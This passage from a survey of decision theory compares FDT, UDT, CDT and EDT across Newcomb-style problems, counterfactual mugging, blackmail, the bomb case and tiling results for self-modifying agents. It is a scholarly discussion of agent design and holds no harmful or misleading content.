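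According to a comment below the post, Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff worked out a simplification in which the axioms need not mention the map or the rival. The notation □ⁿ⊥ stands for ⊥ with *n* boxes in front of it, so □□⊥ means that PA proves that PA proves a contradiction. A theorem of provability logic states that for any sentence built only from the symbols above, the axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥ settles whether it is true if *n* is large enough. So one kind of axiom, a sufficiently strong statement that PA is consistent, is enough for every problem in the class.

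In the button example, the axiom works with *n* = 2 but not with *n* = 1. To find out which button pays $100, a second agent has to prove that the original agent presses left. The *n* = 1 axiom, which says that PA is consistent, does not rule out PA proving itself inconsistent. In that case PA would prove that the original agent's first search succeeds and that it presses left. PA would then prove "if the agent presses right, it gets $100", since a conditional with a false "if" part is true. The original agent would find this proof and press right. The *n* = 2 axiom, ¬□□⊥, excludes this case. An agent with this axiom can prove that the original agent presses left, so it presses right and gets $100.

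The positive and negative results are compatible because they differ in whether the problem or the agent is chosen first. For any given problem, some *n* is large enough. But once an agent's *n* is fixed, someone can build a machine around that agent, and the agent will get $50. Raising *n* defeats that machine, but someone can then build another around the improved agent.

So the theorem does not give a designer one agent that does best on every extensional problem. It does show that the agent falls short on these problems because it lacks logical knowledge, not because it has a bad rule for using that knowledge. The theorem also shares the limits of the proof-searching agent, which needs a halting oracle. Fallenstein, Soares and Kenny Easwaran proved a related result for agents that search only for proofs up to a certain length.

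### Predictors who look for proofs

These theorems do not cover a predictor who fills box B only if PA proves that the agent will take one box, and the claim of optimality fails for such predictors even in very simple problems. Suppose one machine pays a prize if PA proves that the player presses left, and another pays if PA proves that the player presses right. An agent that always presses left wins at the left-paying machine, and an agent that always presses right wins at the right-paying one. No theory of this kind wins at both:

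1. The theory can respond to a machine only through what PA proves about it. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so the theory would find the same proofs at both machines and press the same button. PA can prove this conditional.
2. Suppose the theory wins at both machines. PA must then prove that it presses left at one and right at the other.
3. PA would therefore prove that the theory presses different buttons, and from this and the conditional it would prove that it is itself consistent.
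4. By Gödel's theorem, a consistent system such as PA cannot do this.

A person can easily press left at one machine and right at the other. A theory in this setting can do that too, but PA cannot prove that it does, and these machines pay only for what PA can prove. No choice of extra axioms for the agent will help.

A stronger predictor can remove this particular obstacle. Let PA+1 be PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 be PA+1 with the added axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. A commenter on *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* points out that an agent can win at both machines if they both use PA+100. The agent presses one button if its search for a proof succeeds and the other if it fails. PA+100 can prove that PA is consistent, so it can prove that the search fails.

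But the post itself shows that stronger predictors do not restore optimality in general. It considers an agent that moves up to the next system in this series whenever a search fails. The post constructs a problem in which the predictor cannot foresee what this agent will do, even though her system is stronger than any the agent uses. In another problem she can, but the agent still earns less than a program that always takes the same action.

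### An agent that can simulate its predictor

An agent can do worse because it has more computing power than the predictor. Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can simulate the predictor. The agent works out what the predictor has put in box B, treats the contents as settled and takes both boxes. The predictor cannot simulate the agent, but she can tell by more general reasoning that it will take both, so she leaves box B empty. A less powerful agent might have taken only box B and got the million.

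*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* makes this precise with two proof systems, PA and ZFC. ZFC, the standard set of axioms for set theory, is stronger than PA and can prove that PA is sound.

Suppose the agent searches for ZFC proofs up to some large maximum length, while the predictor searches through all PA proofs. ZFC proves that PA is sound, so it proves that if PA proves the agent takes one box, the agent does. ZFC also proves the converse, because the agent's program stops after a limited number of steps and PA can trace them. The agent can therefore prove that taking one box leads to $1,000,000. It takes one box, and the predictor finds a proof that it will.

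If the two systems are exchanged, the predictor searches for ZFC proofs of limited length and the agent searches through all PA proofs. PA can trace the predictor's search and so prove what is in the box. If the box is full, the agent finds a proof that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000. If it is empty, the agent finds a proof that taking both yields $1,000. The agent takes both either way, and ZFC has a short proof of this, so the predictor leaves the box empty and the agent gets $1,000. The agent has more computing power than the predictor but weaker axioms, and it cannot prove that the predictor is reliable.

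A commenter on the post suggests that an agent in this position may be right to take both boxes, since it does not know that the predictor's system is consistent. But the commenter finds it worrying that PA proves that taking one box would yield nothing and does not prove that it would yield $1,000,000. The box is empty only because the agent takes both, so the proof is a poor guide to what would have happened if the agent had taken one box.

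In *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*, Chris Leong argues that the problem may fall outside the fair class because the predictor succeeds only against algorithms below a certain level of complexity. A respondent who had defined three formal classes of fair problems agrees that it fits none of them. Another imagines a long series of such games in which the predictor learns from the agent's earlier choices. Eventually only the agent's policy matters, not its source code, so the problem looks fair again. A further reply questions the point of excluding a problem that some theory might solve without doing worse elsewhere. A designer needs an agent that does well on the problems it will meet, whatever class they belong to.

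### A tournament with one CDT agent

The button machine is contrived, but Wei Dai proposed a more natural problem of the same kind. Arbital's *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample* presents it in terms of logical decision theories (LDT), the family that includes TDT, UDT and FDT. Ninety-nine LDT agents and one CDT agent play a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that each agent plays every other once and can't tell which kind of agent it is facing. Suppose also that the payoffs are those in a commenter's example. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0.

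An LDT agent that cooperates gets 2 from each of the 98 other LDT agents and 0 from the CDT agent, for a total of 196. If it defected, the other LDT agents would defect too and it would get 99, so it cooperates. The CDT agent defects and gets 99 × 3 = 297. An LDT agent in the CDT agent's place would have cooperated and got 99 × 2 = 198.

Arbital gives two replies. LDT-Prime, a slight variant that does not treat its choice as linked to those of the other 99, would also defect and get 297, and it would still take one box in Newcomb's problem. The CDT agent's success is therefore not due to anything special about CDT. However, a participant in the discussion of drnickbone's problems warns that variants that do not treat their choices as linked will also stop cooperating with one another. If every agent were a different variant, each might get only 99.

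The other reply is that the contestants face different problems, since each LDT agent has 98 opponents who mirror it and the CDT agent has none. Arbital illustrates this with a $20 bill on the pavement. Two days ago, a predictor bombed an orphanage if it predicted that LDT would pick up the bill. The LDT agent therefore leaves the bill, while the CDT agent takes it. The CDT agent thinks the LDT agent passed up money equally available to both, because it believes neither agent's choice now can affect what happened two days ago.

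Arbital concedes that the example technically refutes the claim that LDT does well on every problem that is fair for CDT and on some others too. The problem is also extensional under the formal definition, because when the other 99 agents cooperate, any agent in the last seat gets 297 by defecting and 198 by cooperating. LDT therefore does worse on an extensional problem.

The CDT agent's advantage in the tournament depends on its opponents being unable to identify it. Barasz and colleagues construct agents that read an opponent's source code and cooperate with suitable opponents, including ones with different programs, but never with one that defects. Among agents like these, a CDT agent that defects against everyone would score 1 in each match, for a total of 99.

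### The procreation case

Schwarz's story of the miserable father raises the same question about what to hold fixed when comparing theories. Of two sons whose fathers both followed FDT, the one who follows FDT has children and is miserable, while the one who follows CDT stays childless and is happy.

Heighn, in *A reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory*, replies that the two sons face different problems, since only one of them shares his father's theory. Heighn proposes a version called Procreation*, in which the father follows whatever theory the child follows. With the values used before (100 for a childless life, 40 for a life with children and 0 for not existing), and if agents with the same theory always choose alike, the results are:

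| | Father follows FDT | Father follows CDT | Father follows the child's theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child follows FDT | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Child follows CDT | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Heighn also claims that FDT does better when the father follows CDT, because an FDT child could then stay childless and happy. This seems mistaken, since a father who follows CDT has no children, so the FDT child would not exist either. Procreation* does favor FDT, and it resembles the twin prisoner's dilemma because the father uses the same theory as the child. Schwarz's original resembles drnickbone's problems because it fixes the father's theory as FDT and compares children who follow different theories.

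In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3*, Heighn argues that the original problem makes FDT agents worse off because they follow FDT, not because of what they decide. Omnizoid answers that they could do better by following CDT and remaining childless. Heighn objects that the son has to choose whether to have children, not which theory to follow. In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, omnizoid maintains that a world can be rigged so that rational agents get worse payoffs. Gibbard and Harper defended CDT in Newcomb's problem the same way, and each side uses this defence for the problems where its own theory does worse.

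A commenter on Schwarz's review argues that the procreation case is impossible. If the father had children only because his own father would have reasoned likewise, the same must be true of the grandfather and every earlier ancestor. But some ancestor must have lacked this reason and would have had no children, so the family could never have begun. Schwarz answers that he meant a case in which the father's decision probably, but not certainly, matches the son's. Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but he sees no such advantage in the procreation case.

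Schwarz would prefer to test theories by their results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. He thinks selfish CDT agents generally do better on this test than selfish FDT agents, because someone who has already received a blackmail letter does better by paying. He admits that he cannot prove his test is better. A commenter on Heighn's post quotes Caspar Oesterheld, who suspects that agreeing on a measure of performance is about as hard as agreeing on a decision theory.

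## Choosing a single act or a plan for every observation

The results on optimality concern an agent that makes one choice and observes nothing relevant beforehand. Most agents do observe something relevant first, and what they observe may depend on a prediction of their choice. Yudkowsky's definition of a decision-determined problem excludes such cases because it allows the mechanism to depend only on decisions the agent is certain to face.

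### A choice that may never arise

Suppose box B in Newcomb's problem is transparent. The predictor fills it with $1,000,000 if she expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full, and otherwise leaves it empty. A perfect predictor never shows a full box to an agent that would take both, so that agent's winnings depend on a choice it never gets to make. The problem therefore falls outside the class, and Gloria has no advice for it.

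The natural repair is to replace decision types with policies. A policy assigns an act to every observation the agent might make, and here there are four of them. If the predictor is right 99% of the time about the response to a full box, their average winnings are:

| On seeing B full | On seeing B empty | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Only box B | Only box B | $990,000 |
| Only box B | Both boxes | $990,010 |
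| Both boxes | Only box B | $10,010 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | $11,000 |

A version of Gloria who knows this table will choose the second policy. The wider class still includes all the old problems, because a policy specifies what the agent does at every decision. But the number of policies grows quickly, and with two acts and twenty possible observations there are more than a million.

The wider class also brings a conflict that is less obvious in Newcomb's original problem. An agent that sees a full box knows that taking both boxes would give it $1,001,000, but the best policy requires it to leave $1,000 behind. A designer who adopts the wider class must accept that the best policy can require an act that is plainly worse given what the agent has seen.

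### What each theory does with an observation

CDT and EDT agents both condition on what they see. An agent of either kind that sees a full box compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and takes both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold. If it chooses without looking, it takes one box and expects $990,000. If it looks, it will take both boxes, and it expects only $11,000 because the predictor foresees this. It would therefore pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold.

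FDT responds to an observation by changing which variable it intervenes on. Its graph has one variable for what the decision function returns on seeing a full box and another for what it returns on seeing an empty one. An agent that sees a full box sets the first variable and recomputes everything that depends on it, including whether the box would have been full. Let *q* be its probability of taking both boxes on seeing an empty one. Then:

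Only box B: 990,000 + 10q

Both boxes: 10,010 + 990q

The agent takes only box B whatever *q* is. When it imagines taking both, it imagines a world in which it would probably have seen an empty box.

This equation still selects one act for one observation. Yudkowsky and Soares say in their notes that they prefer a version that selects a whole policy, but they set it aside because they think the difference matters only in problems with several agents.

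UDT exists in both forms. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, write them with the agent's prior probabilities *p*, its utility U and a symbol π* for its own policy:

UDT 1.0: on observing *o*, choose the act *a* that maximises E_p[U | π*(o) = a]

UDT 1.1: choose the policy π that maximises E_p[U | π* = π], then do what it assigns to *o*

Neither version updates *p* on the observation. Both use conditional expectations where FDT uses interventions, which brings UDT closer in spirit to EDT.

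The first version, UDT 1.0, can fail to coordinate its own choices. This can happen in the earlier left-or-right game for an agent with no memory if a green button replaces left, a red button replaces right, and the agent is told which turn it is on. Pressing green both times still pays $10, pressing red both times pays $5, and pressing one of each pays nothing. The two turns are now different observations, so UDT 1.0 chooses its response to each separately. If it thinks its other response is red with probability *r*, red is worth 5r and green is worth 10(1 − r), so it presses red whenever *r* exceeds two thirds. An agent that expects to press red on both turns will therefore do so. UDT 1.1 compares the four complete policies and presses green twice.

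FDT's one-act equation has the same weakness if its graph does not link the two responses. The choice between acts and policies can therefore matter even for a single agent, unless we count its two turns as two agents.

An agent using Yudkowsky's TDT updates on its observations before it calculates expected utility. Its choice with transparent boxes depends on how one reads the procedure. It takes both boxes if it holds fixed the fact that the box is full, but only one if it recomputes everything downstream of its output, including the contents it has just seen. The second reading fits the usual view that a TDT agent pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, which has the same structure. A TDT agent does not pay in the next problem under either reading.

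### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov introduced counterfactual mugging in 2009. In the version that Demski and colleagues use, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, she asks the agent for $10. If the coin lands tails, she gives the agent $100, provided that the agent would have paid after heads. The agent knows all this, and the coin has landed heads.

| | Before the toss | After heads |
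|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = $45 | −$10 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 |

CDT and EDT use the last column and recommend refusing. TDT also recommends refusing, because it recomputes only what depends on the agent's output, and the coin does not, so TDT still takes it to have landed heads. UDT uses the middle column and recommends paying. FDT does too, because it sets the output for the input "asked for $10" without first conditioning on heads, and so counts the reward that depends on this output after tails.

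Paying the mugger is harder to accept than taking only one transparent box, because the agent that leaves the $1,000 behind still gets a million dollars. The agent that pays gets nothing in return, and it knows as it pays that it could have received the reward only in a situation that did not occur.

The main argument for paying is that any of these agents would have bound itself to pay if it had heard about the game before the toss. Demski and colleagues suggest thinking of UDT as maximising the total welfare of an agent's possible selves. But someone who cares only about what happens in the actual world can agree that the policy was a good bet and still see no reason to pay after losing the toss.

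### Mechanical blackmail

Policies can also require an agent to accept a large loss. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer with a program that will publish information damaging to both her and her victim, costing each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, only a $1,000 payment from the victim can stop it. She runs the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. The victim then receives a letter saying that it is running.

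CDT and EDT recommend paying, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she runs the program. Agents that follow either theory would spend money in advance to bind themselves to refuse. FDT compares what would happen if the agent's decision function returned "pay" or "refuse" on reading the letter. If the predictor is perfect, an agent that would refuse never gets the letter.

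Now suppose that she always recognises a victim who would pay, but mistakes a refuser for a payer with probability *e*. The average results are:

Pay: −1,000

Refuse: −1,000,000e

Refusing is better when the error rate *e* is below 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares use a rate of 0.09%, at which refusers lose $900 on average and FDT refuses. They say FDT would pay if the rate were 0.011%, but refusers would then lose only $110 on average. The figure is probably a mistake for 0.11%, at which they would lose $1,100. If the blackmailer also overlooks payers with probability *e*, the break-even rate falls only slightly, to about 0.0999%.

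At an error rate of 0.09%, FDT still recommends refusing, even though a victim holding the letter knows that the predictor has made a mistake. The program is running, and refusing will cost $999,000 more than paying. Among 10,000 potential victims who would all refuse, about nine lose $1,000,000 each, or $9 million in total. If all of them would pay, they lose $10 million in total. The policy of refusing saves $1 million overall, but each of the nine would have been much better off paying.

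### The bomb

MacAskill's critique of FDT illustrates this drawback with an extreme case. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if it takes that box. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent's choice. She would put a bomb in Left if she predicted Right, and nothing in either box if she predicted Left. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion. The agent can see the bomb, and a note explains that the predictor predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never meet a predictor again.

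Let *L* be the agent's loss from burning to death, measured in dollars. We can compare two responses to seeing the bomb:

Take Left: an average loss of L / 10²⁴

Take Right: a loss of $100

FDT recommends Left unless *L* is greater than 10²⁶ dollars. An agent that follows FDT and values its life at a trillion dollars would therefore burn to death to save $100. MacAskill objects that this violates the very weak principle that an agent that knows exactly what each option will bring should choose the one with the best result. CDT and EDT satisfy this principle and recommend Right. He makes the agent the last person alive so that nobody can defend Left as a way to build a reputation or do better with a later predictor.

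A defender of FDT can reply that agents who would take Left almost never see a bomb. Out of a trillion trillion such agents, one dies and the rest save $100 each. Before the prediction, an agent with these values would choose to be the kind that takes Left. Yudkowsky and Soares do not discuss the bomb, but they accept the general point that an agent should follow the best response even if that response does badly in the world the agent observes.

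This reply explains why Left is part of the better policy, but MacAskill asked what to do in the one case where that policy fails. The reply would be stronger if the predictor could not err, because an agent disposed to take Left would then never find a bomb there, rather than finding one very rarely.

The bomb case has the same structure as mechanical blackmail with a small error rate. If the blackmail victim should refuse because refusers do better on average, the same reasoning supports choosing Left. Someone who finds Left absurd therefore has a reason to doubt that the victim should refuse after the letter arrives. The size of the loss and the rarity of the error affect our intuitions about each case, but FDT already accounts for both.

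### Two ideas of what a decision problem is

The two sides may mean different things by "a decision problem". It could be an agent's position at one moment, made up of its beliefs and available acts. The bomb is then a fixed part of the problem, and Right is clearly better. Or it could be a whole setup that runs whichever decision procedure we put into it, perhaps several times, and returns a result. On this view, the sight of the bomb is one of the inputs on which the predictor may test the procedure, and a procedure that outputs "Left" for that input gets better results on average.

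One could say that CDT and UDT need not conflict because they answer different questions: CDT identifies the best act in a situation, and UDT identifies the best policy for the whole setup. MacAskill holds a similar view. But an agent that faces both questions must still choose one action when it sees the bomb. An agent's decisions also normally serve a common purpose, and acts that each look best at the time can together defeat it, as when a victim's readiness to pay attracts blackmail.

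Thinking in terms of arrangements lets us check whether an agent could be in the position described. With transparent boxes, we can run the predictor on any procedure, fill the box accordingly and show it to the agent. The smoking lesion fails this check for CDT as well as for EDT. An agent that knows it follows CDT expects to smoke whether or not it has the lesion, so we can put it in this problem only by giving it false beliefs about itself.

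UDT has the best policy for each arrangement if we judge procedures by their average results, and only where their beliefs match what happens. This result is limited because the agent's position at a given moment does not specify what probabilities it should have had before it observed anything. UDT has to supply those probabilities itself, and no single prior suits every arrangement. CDT and EDT don't need such a prior because they use only the agent's current beliefs, plus a causal graph in CDT's case.

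The appeal to a common purpose does not work for an agent that wants good results only in the actual world, because its possible selves after heads and after tails want different things. Such an agent can refuse the mugger without defeating any purpose those selves share. A designer who wants this kind of agent could treat some facts, such as how the coin landed, as settling what the agent cares about. The agent would update fully on these facts and remain updateless about the others. Nobody has yet given a general rule for sorting facts into the two groups.

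### Choosing a policy while still updating

An agent that chooses a whole policy can still take into account what it has seen. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) extends both theories to agents that alternate between acting and observing. In this setting, a hidden state of the environment may influence both the agent's actions and its observations.

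Everitt and colleagues find two natural versions of EDT. The action-evidential version treats only the next act as evidence about the hidden state. The policy-evidential version treats the agent's whole future policy as evidence, including what it would do in situations that may never arise. CDT has only one version, because intervening on a later act provides no evidence about the hidden state and comes too late to influence the next observation. They prove that intervening on the whole policy gives the same probability for the next observation as intervening on the next act alone.

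The two versions of EDT disagree in a problem about the parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. The agent may first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. If it skips the doctor, it may meet a kitten and have to decide whether to pet it. Both versions would leave the kitten alone, since petting it is a sign of the parasite. The policy-evidential agent takes this plan as evidence from the start that it is probably healthy, so it skips the doctor. The action-evidential agent does not count the plan as evidence until it meets a kitten, so it sees the doctor.

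Two variants of Newcomb's problem separate EDT from CDT. In one, the agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that charges it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. In the other, it can look inside box B before choosing.

| | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Does not sign, takes one box | Does not sign, takes one box | Signs, takes one box |
| Looking | Does not look, takes one box | Does not look, takes one box | Does not mind looking, takes both |
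| Kitten | Sees the doctor, would not pet | Skips the doctor, would not pet | Sees the doctor, would pet |

The CDT agent signs the contract only if the predictor has not yet made her forecast. The contract makes taking both boxes $1,000 worse than taking one, so a correct predictor fills the box and the agent keeps $700,000. An EDT agent gets the full million without a contract. But even the policy-evidential agent has to avoid looking in the box, because it would update on the contents and then take both boxes. It also cannot make rain less likely by planning to do something very improbable if it rains. Everitt and colleagues require a plan that the agent would still want to carry out when the time comes, and in the rain it would usually prefer to do something else. UDT drops this requirement, so it can keep a plan to pay the mugger.

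### A causal theory of policies

In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett tries to get the benefits of choosing policies from physical causation alone. His policy-based CDT adds a variable for the agent's policy to the causal graph, with arrows to the agent's act and to any forecast based on the policy. To evaluate an act, the agent intervenes on this variable and asks what it would cause by being the kind of agent that does that act. Because a physical system could have implemented a different policy, the agent never has to reason from a logically impossible output.

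The theory must specify which physical system the variable represents. Barnett chooses the earliest one that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure, such as its original source code. This choice answers an objection based on a problem from Soares and Fallenstein. In that problem, a researcher who already has an agent's original code can release a virus that costs her and the agent $150 each unless the agent pays $100. She will release it only if she expects payment. Before she decides, the agent may rewrite itself to always refuse.

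If the agent follows CDT and gives the attack a fixed probability *p*, it expects to lose 150p if it rewrites itself and 100p if it doesn't, so it doesn't. Soares and Fallenstein thought that a policy-based CDT would make the same mistake, because nothing the agent does now affects the researcher's copy. Barnett replies that the agent's policy is in the original code, which influences both the copy and the agent's later acts, so under his theory the agent should refuse.

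In Barnett's version, the recommendation depends on the history of the code, so copies that have no suitable physical link don't cooperate. Barnett imagines a professor who writes a complete decision algorithm on a whiteboard. Two students each build an agent from it, and the agents play a prisoner's dilemma. They cooperate because the writing is a common cause of both policies. If the professor instead only tells the students to build an agent with their favorite decision theory, they might happen to write the same algorithm. Each policy would then have its own physical origin, so intervening on one would leave the other unchanged, and the agents would defect. FDT would cooperate in both cases because the same function determines both acts.

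### Deciding what to ignore

Barnett's theory also needs a rule about observations. In his version of counterfactual mugging, the agent is asked for $5 after tails and would have received $1,000,000 after heads. The agent refuses if it conditions on tails, but if it treats the coin as still random, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1,000,000 = $499,997.50. Barnett tells the agent to ignore anything it observed after its policy was fixed, so it pays. He admits that he has no compelling argument for this in the mugging case, and relies on cases like Parfit's hitchhiker, where ignoring an observation lets an agent make promises that others can trust.

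Barnett also considers a cheat who tosses a coin until it lands tails and only then asks for the money. This is a different problem because the cheat never risks paying the reward, and Barnett's theory recommends refusing. Refusing is sound if the agent can tell which game it is in. If it can't, it must assign a probability to the offer being honest, and with Barnett's stakes even a very small probability makes paying the better policy.

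The rule does not require an agent to assume that it has always acted well. In an example Barnett develops from a suggestion by Hilary Greaves, a gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent. The agent may have registered last year for a $100 discount, but it cannot remember. The best complete plan was to register and then join. If *p* is the probability that it did register, joining now is worth

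50p − 50(1 − p) = 100p − 50,

so it should join only if *p* is above one half. Barnett's agent gets this right because its present policy covers the decision about joining and leaves the earlier act uncertain.

The philosopher Christopher Meacham's theory discards more information, because it evaluates policies with an agent's "initial credences", the probabilities the agent should have had with no evidence at all. Barnett objects that Newcomb's problem gives us a reason to consider the choice from an earlier time, but no reason to discard everything the agent has learned. For example, an agent needs its knowledge of how the predictor works to see that one-boxing earns more money.

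UDT may not need a separate rule about what to ignore. Demski and colleagues give a version of counterfactual mugging in which the coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at the start. The agent sees some practice tosses before the real one. Suppose first that, after tails, the predictor asks what the agent would have done after heads given the same practice tosses. If *h* is the probability of heads in light of those tosses, paying is better when

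100(1 − h) > 10h, or h < 10/11.

After *n* practice tosses that all land heads, *h* is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The agent should be indifferent after nine heads and refuse after ten. UDT 1.1 makes this choice without updating its prior, because it compares policies that respond differently to different practice results.

If the predictor's reward instead depends on how often the agent would pay across every series of practice tosses it might have seen, then paying after any one series also earns something in cases where the agent saw a different one. UDT 1.1 therefore pays whichever series it has seen, as it would with a fair coin. So the agent uses the evidence from the practice tosses exactly when the predictor does.

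UDT chooses as if it had updated on an observation when its response to that observation changes neither the probability of making any observation nor the results of making a different one. An ordinary forecast of rain meets this condition, because whether it rains doesn't depend on a prediction of who will carry an umbrella. This is the kind of agreement the design requires, since a single rule lets UDT behave like an ordinary updating theory when only acts matter and depart from it when a predictor considers what the agent would do in other situations.

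### When an updateless agent would keep its theory

The design also requires that the agent not want to replace its way of deciding. Demski and colleagues say that an agent's properties "tile" if the agent has no reason to change them over time. They study agents that can modify themselves in ways that force certain responses to later observations, and prove three theorems about UDT.

The first concerns UDT 1.1 and assumes only that the agent expects the same utility from any two policies that lead to the same outward behavior. For every policy that involves self-modification, another leads to the same behavior without it. The two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The assumption rules out worlds that reward an agent for its programming language or for rewriting itself.

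Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because UDT 1.1 chooses everything in one calculation, so no stage of the agent has to trust another. A powerful agent could not realistically work out every response in advance, so it would have to trust its later decisions without knowing what they will be.

UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately, so it faces this problem of trust. The second theorem shows that it never strictly prefers a self-modifying action if a further condition holds. Whenever some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's responses must also look at least as good when considered separately. This condition fails in the example of the red and green buttons. Pressing green twice is the better policy, but an agent that expects to press red on its other turn sees no gain in pressing green on this one, so it would have a reason to modify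 itself. Demski and colleagues acknowledge that the condition comes close to assuming that the agent already trusts its own decisions.

The third theorem replaces it with five assumptions:

1. A self-modifying action changes only one response, which belongs to a different observation and is not itself a self-modification.
2. The agent expects the same utility from forcing a response as from acting the same way outwardly when it would have given that response anyway.
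3. When it considers two responses together, it expects the one its calculation would select to do at least as well as the best specific choice it can evaluate now.
4. It is certain that the best later response, considered separately, is also best in combination with its best present act that does not modify itself.
5. It knows that it will decide by UDT 1.0, though it need not know what it will choose.

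Under these assumptions, the agent can reason about its decision rule and conclude that forcing a later response is no better than leaving the choice to its later self. This comes closer to the trust a real agent would need. But Demski and colleagues consider the third assumption very strong, comparing it to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing which move it is. The proof also requires the agent to form accurate expectations about its own expectations.

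They present all three theorems as sketches. They think the limit on self-modification could be much weaker, but expect some limit to remain for an agent that learns, because it can never observe all the consequences of a permanent change to itself.

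## Reaching the same choices without dependence on a function

FDT and UDT both require working out what would follow if an abstract function returned a different output, and nobody has a general account of how to do that. Other theorists have tried to get the same choices from physical causes, ordinary probabilities and an agent's uncertainty about where it is. If one of these approaches worked, a designer would not have to specify which systems compute the same function or to reason from a logically impossible output.

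### Putting the decision situation into the graph

Wolfgang Spohn was a committed two-boxer from 1976 until he began to find the usual excuse, that the predictor rewards irrationality, self-pitying. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, argues that causal theorists should take only box B. His causal graph has a separate node for the agent's "decision situation", meaning the beliefs, desires and intention that produce the act:

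act ← decision situation → prediction → contents of box B

In Spohn's graph, the central node stands for a physical state of the agent, and each arrow represents ordinary causation. FDT's graph has the same shape, but its central node stands for the output of a function.

The agent still has to decide, and it cannot do so by treating its own decision as a known fact. Spohn therefore converts the graph into one without the extra node:

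1. Delete the decision situation and link its causes directly to its effects.
2. If the deleted node affected both the act and something else, draw an arrow from the act to that other thing.
3. Cut every arrow that leads into the act.
4. Choose the act with the highest expected utility, using the probabilities in the graph that remains.

In Newcomb's problem, this leaves an arrow from the act to the prediction. The arrow points backward in time, but it only represents the fact that the act and the prediction had a common cause. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, taking only box B has an expected payoff of $990,000, and taking both boxes has an expected payoff of $11,000.

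In the gum problem, the CGTA gene influences the decision situation, which influences chewing. Step 1 draws an arrow from the gene to chewing, and step 3 cuts it. The probability of having the gene therefore stays at one half, and the agent chews because this lowers its risk of death from 55% to 48.5%. Spohn gives the same verdict on the smoking version. If the decision situation has no side effects, step 2 adds nothing and the rule is the same as CDT. Action-determined problems with a single decision fall under this case, but Spohn leaves open which rule is right for a series of decisions.

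The choice in Newcomb's problem depends on which way the arrow in step 2 points. If the arrow followed the order of events, it would run from the prediction to the act, step 3 would remove it, and the agent would take both boxes. Spohn argues that timing should not matter. If deciding had a side effect that came after the act, an arrow following the order of events would run from the act to that effect and survive step 3, so an arrow from the act to an earlier side effect should survive too. A two-boxer can also treat the two arrows alike by deleting both, since the act causes neither effect.

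Spohn tries to make the result more intuitive with a variant in which the desire to smoke itself causes cancer, by some route other than smoking. He says that a rational person would not have the desire and so would not smoke. This is good advice for someone who can still shape her desires, but someone who already has the desire gains nothing by abstaining. A two-boxer will say that an agent likewise gains nothing by one-boxing once the prediction has been made.

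Spohn's best case is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers $10,000 to anyone who, by midnight, intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day that causes a few hours of misery but no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks for the intention, and the reward does not depend on drinking the toxin. By noon there is no reason to drink, so it seems that nobody who foresees this can form the intention. Spohn replies that being decided includes refusing to reconsider, so a person who decides before midnight gets the money and then drinks without further thought.

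The scientist asks for an early decision, but Newcomb's agent may first hear of the boxes after the predictor has filled them. Spohn suggests that such an agent was committed to one-boxing all along and discovers this by deliberating. He compares this to how people can believe there are no polar bears in Africa without having considered the question. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account. *When to take one box, when to take two* objects that people can reconsider a view they already hold and reach a different conclusion.

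The objection matters because the theory recommends one-boxing only if the decision situation itself causes the prediction. Suppose that the predictor relies on an earlier cause, such as the agent's upbringing:

act ← decision situation ← upbringing → prediction

The conversion now leaves no arrow from the act to the prediction, so the agent takes both boxes. Ellery Eells drew a graph of this kind in 1982, and Spohn agrees that it supports two-boxing. Twins who decide in separate rooms would also defect under this rule, because neither twin's decision situation causes the other's. Spohn's agent therefore does well against predictors who detect a decision it has already made, but not against those who work out what it will choose before it decides.

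### Following EDT when outside facts determine the act

The philosopher Boris Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, starts from a bet devised by Arif Ahmed that needs no predictor. An agent is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything it does. It can raise its arm or leave it down, and its payoff depends on whether yesterday's state of the universe, together with the laws, guarantees that the arm stays down:

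| | Arm guaranteed to stay down | Not guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Leave arm down | $1 | −$10 |

The agent cannot influence the past or the laws, so CDT recommends raising the arm, which pays $9 more whether or not the agent was guaranteed to leave it down. But anyone who raises the arm in this world was not guaranteed to leave it down and so loses $1, while anyone who leaves it down wins $1. Kment agrees with Ahmed that only leaving it down is rational. Gloria, who picks the best-rewarded decision type, would also leave it down.

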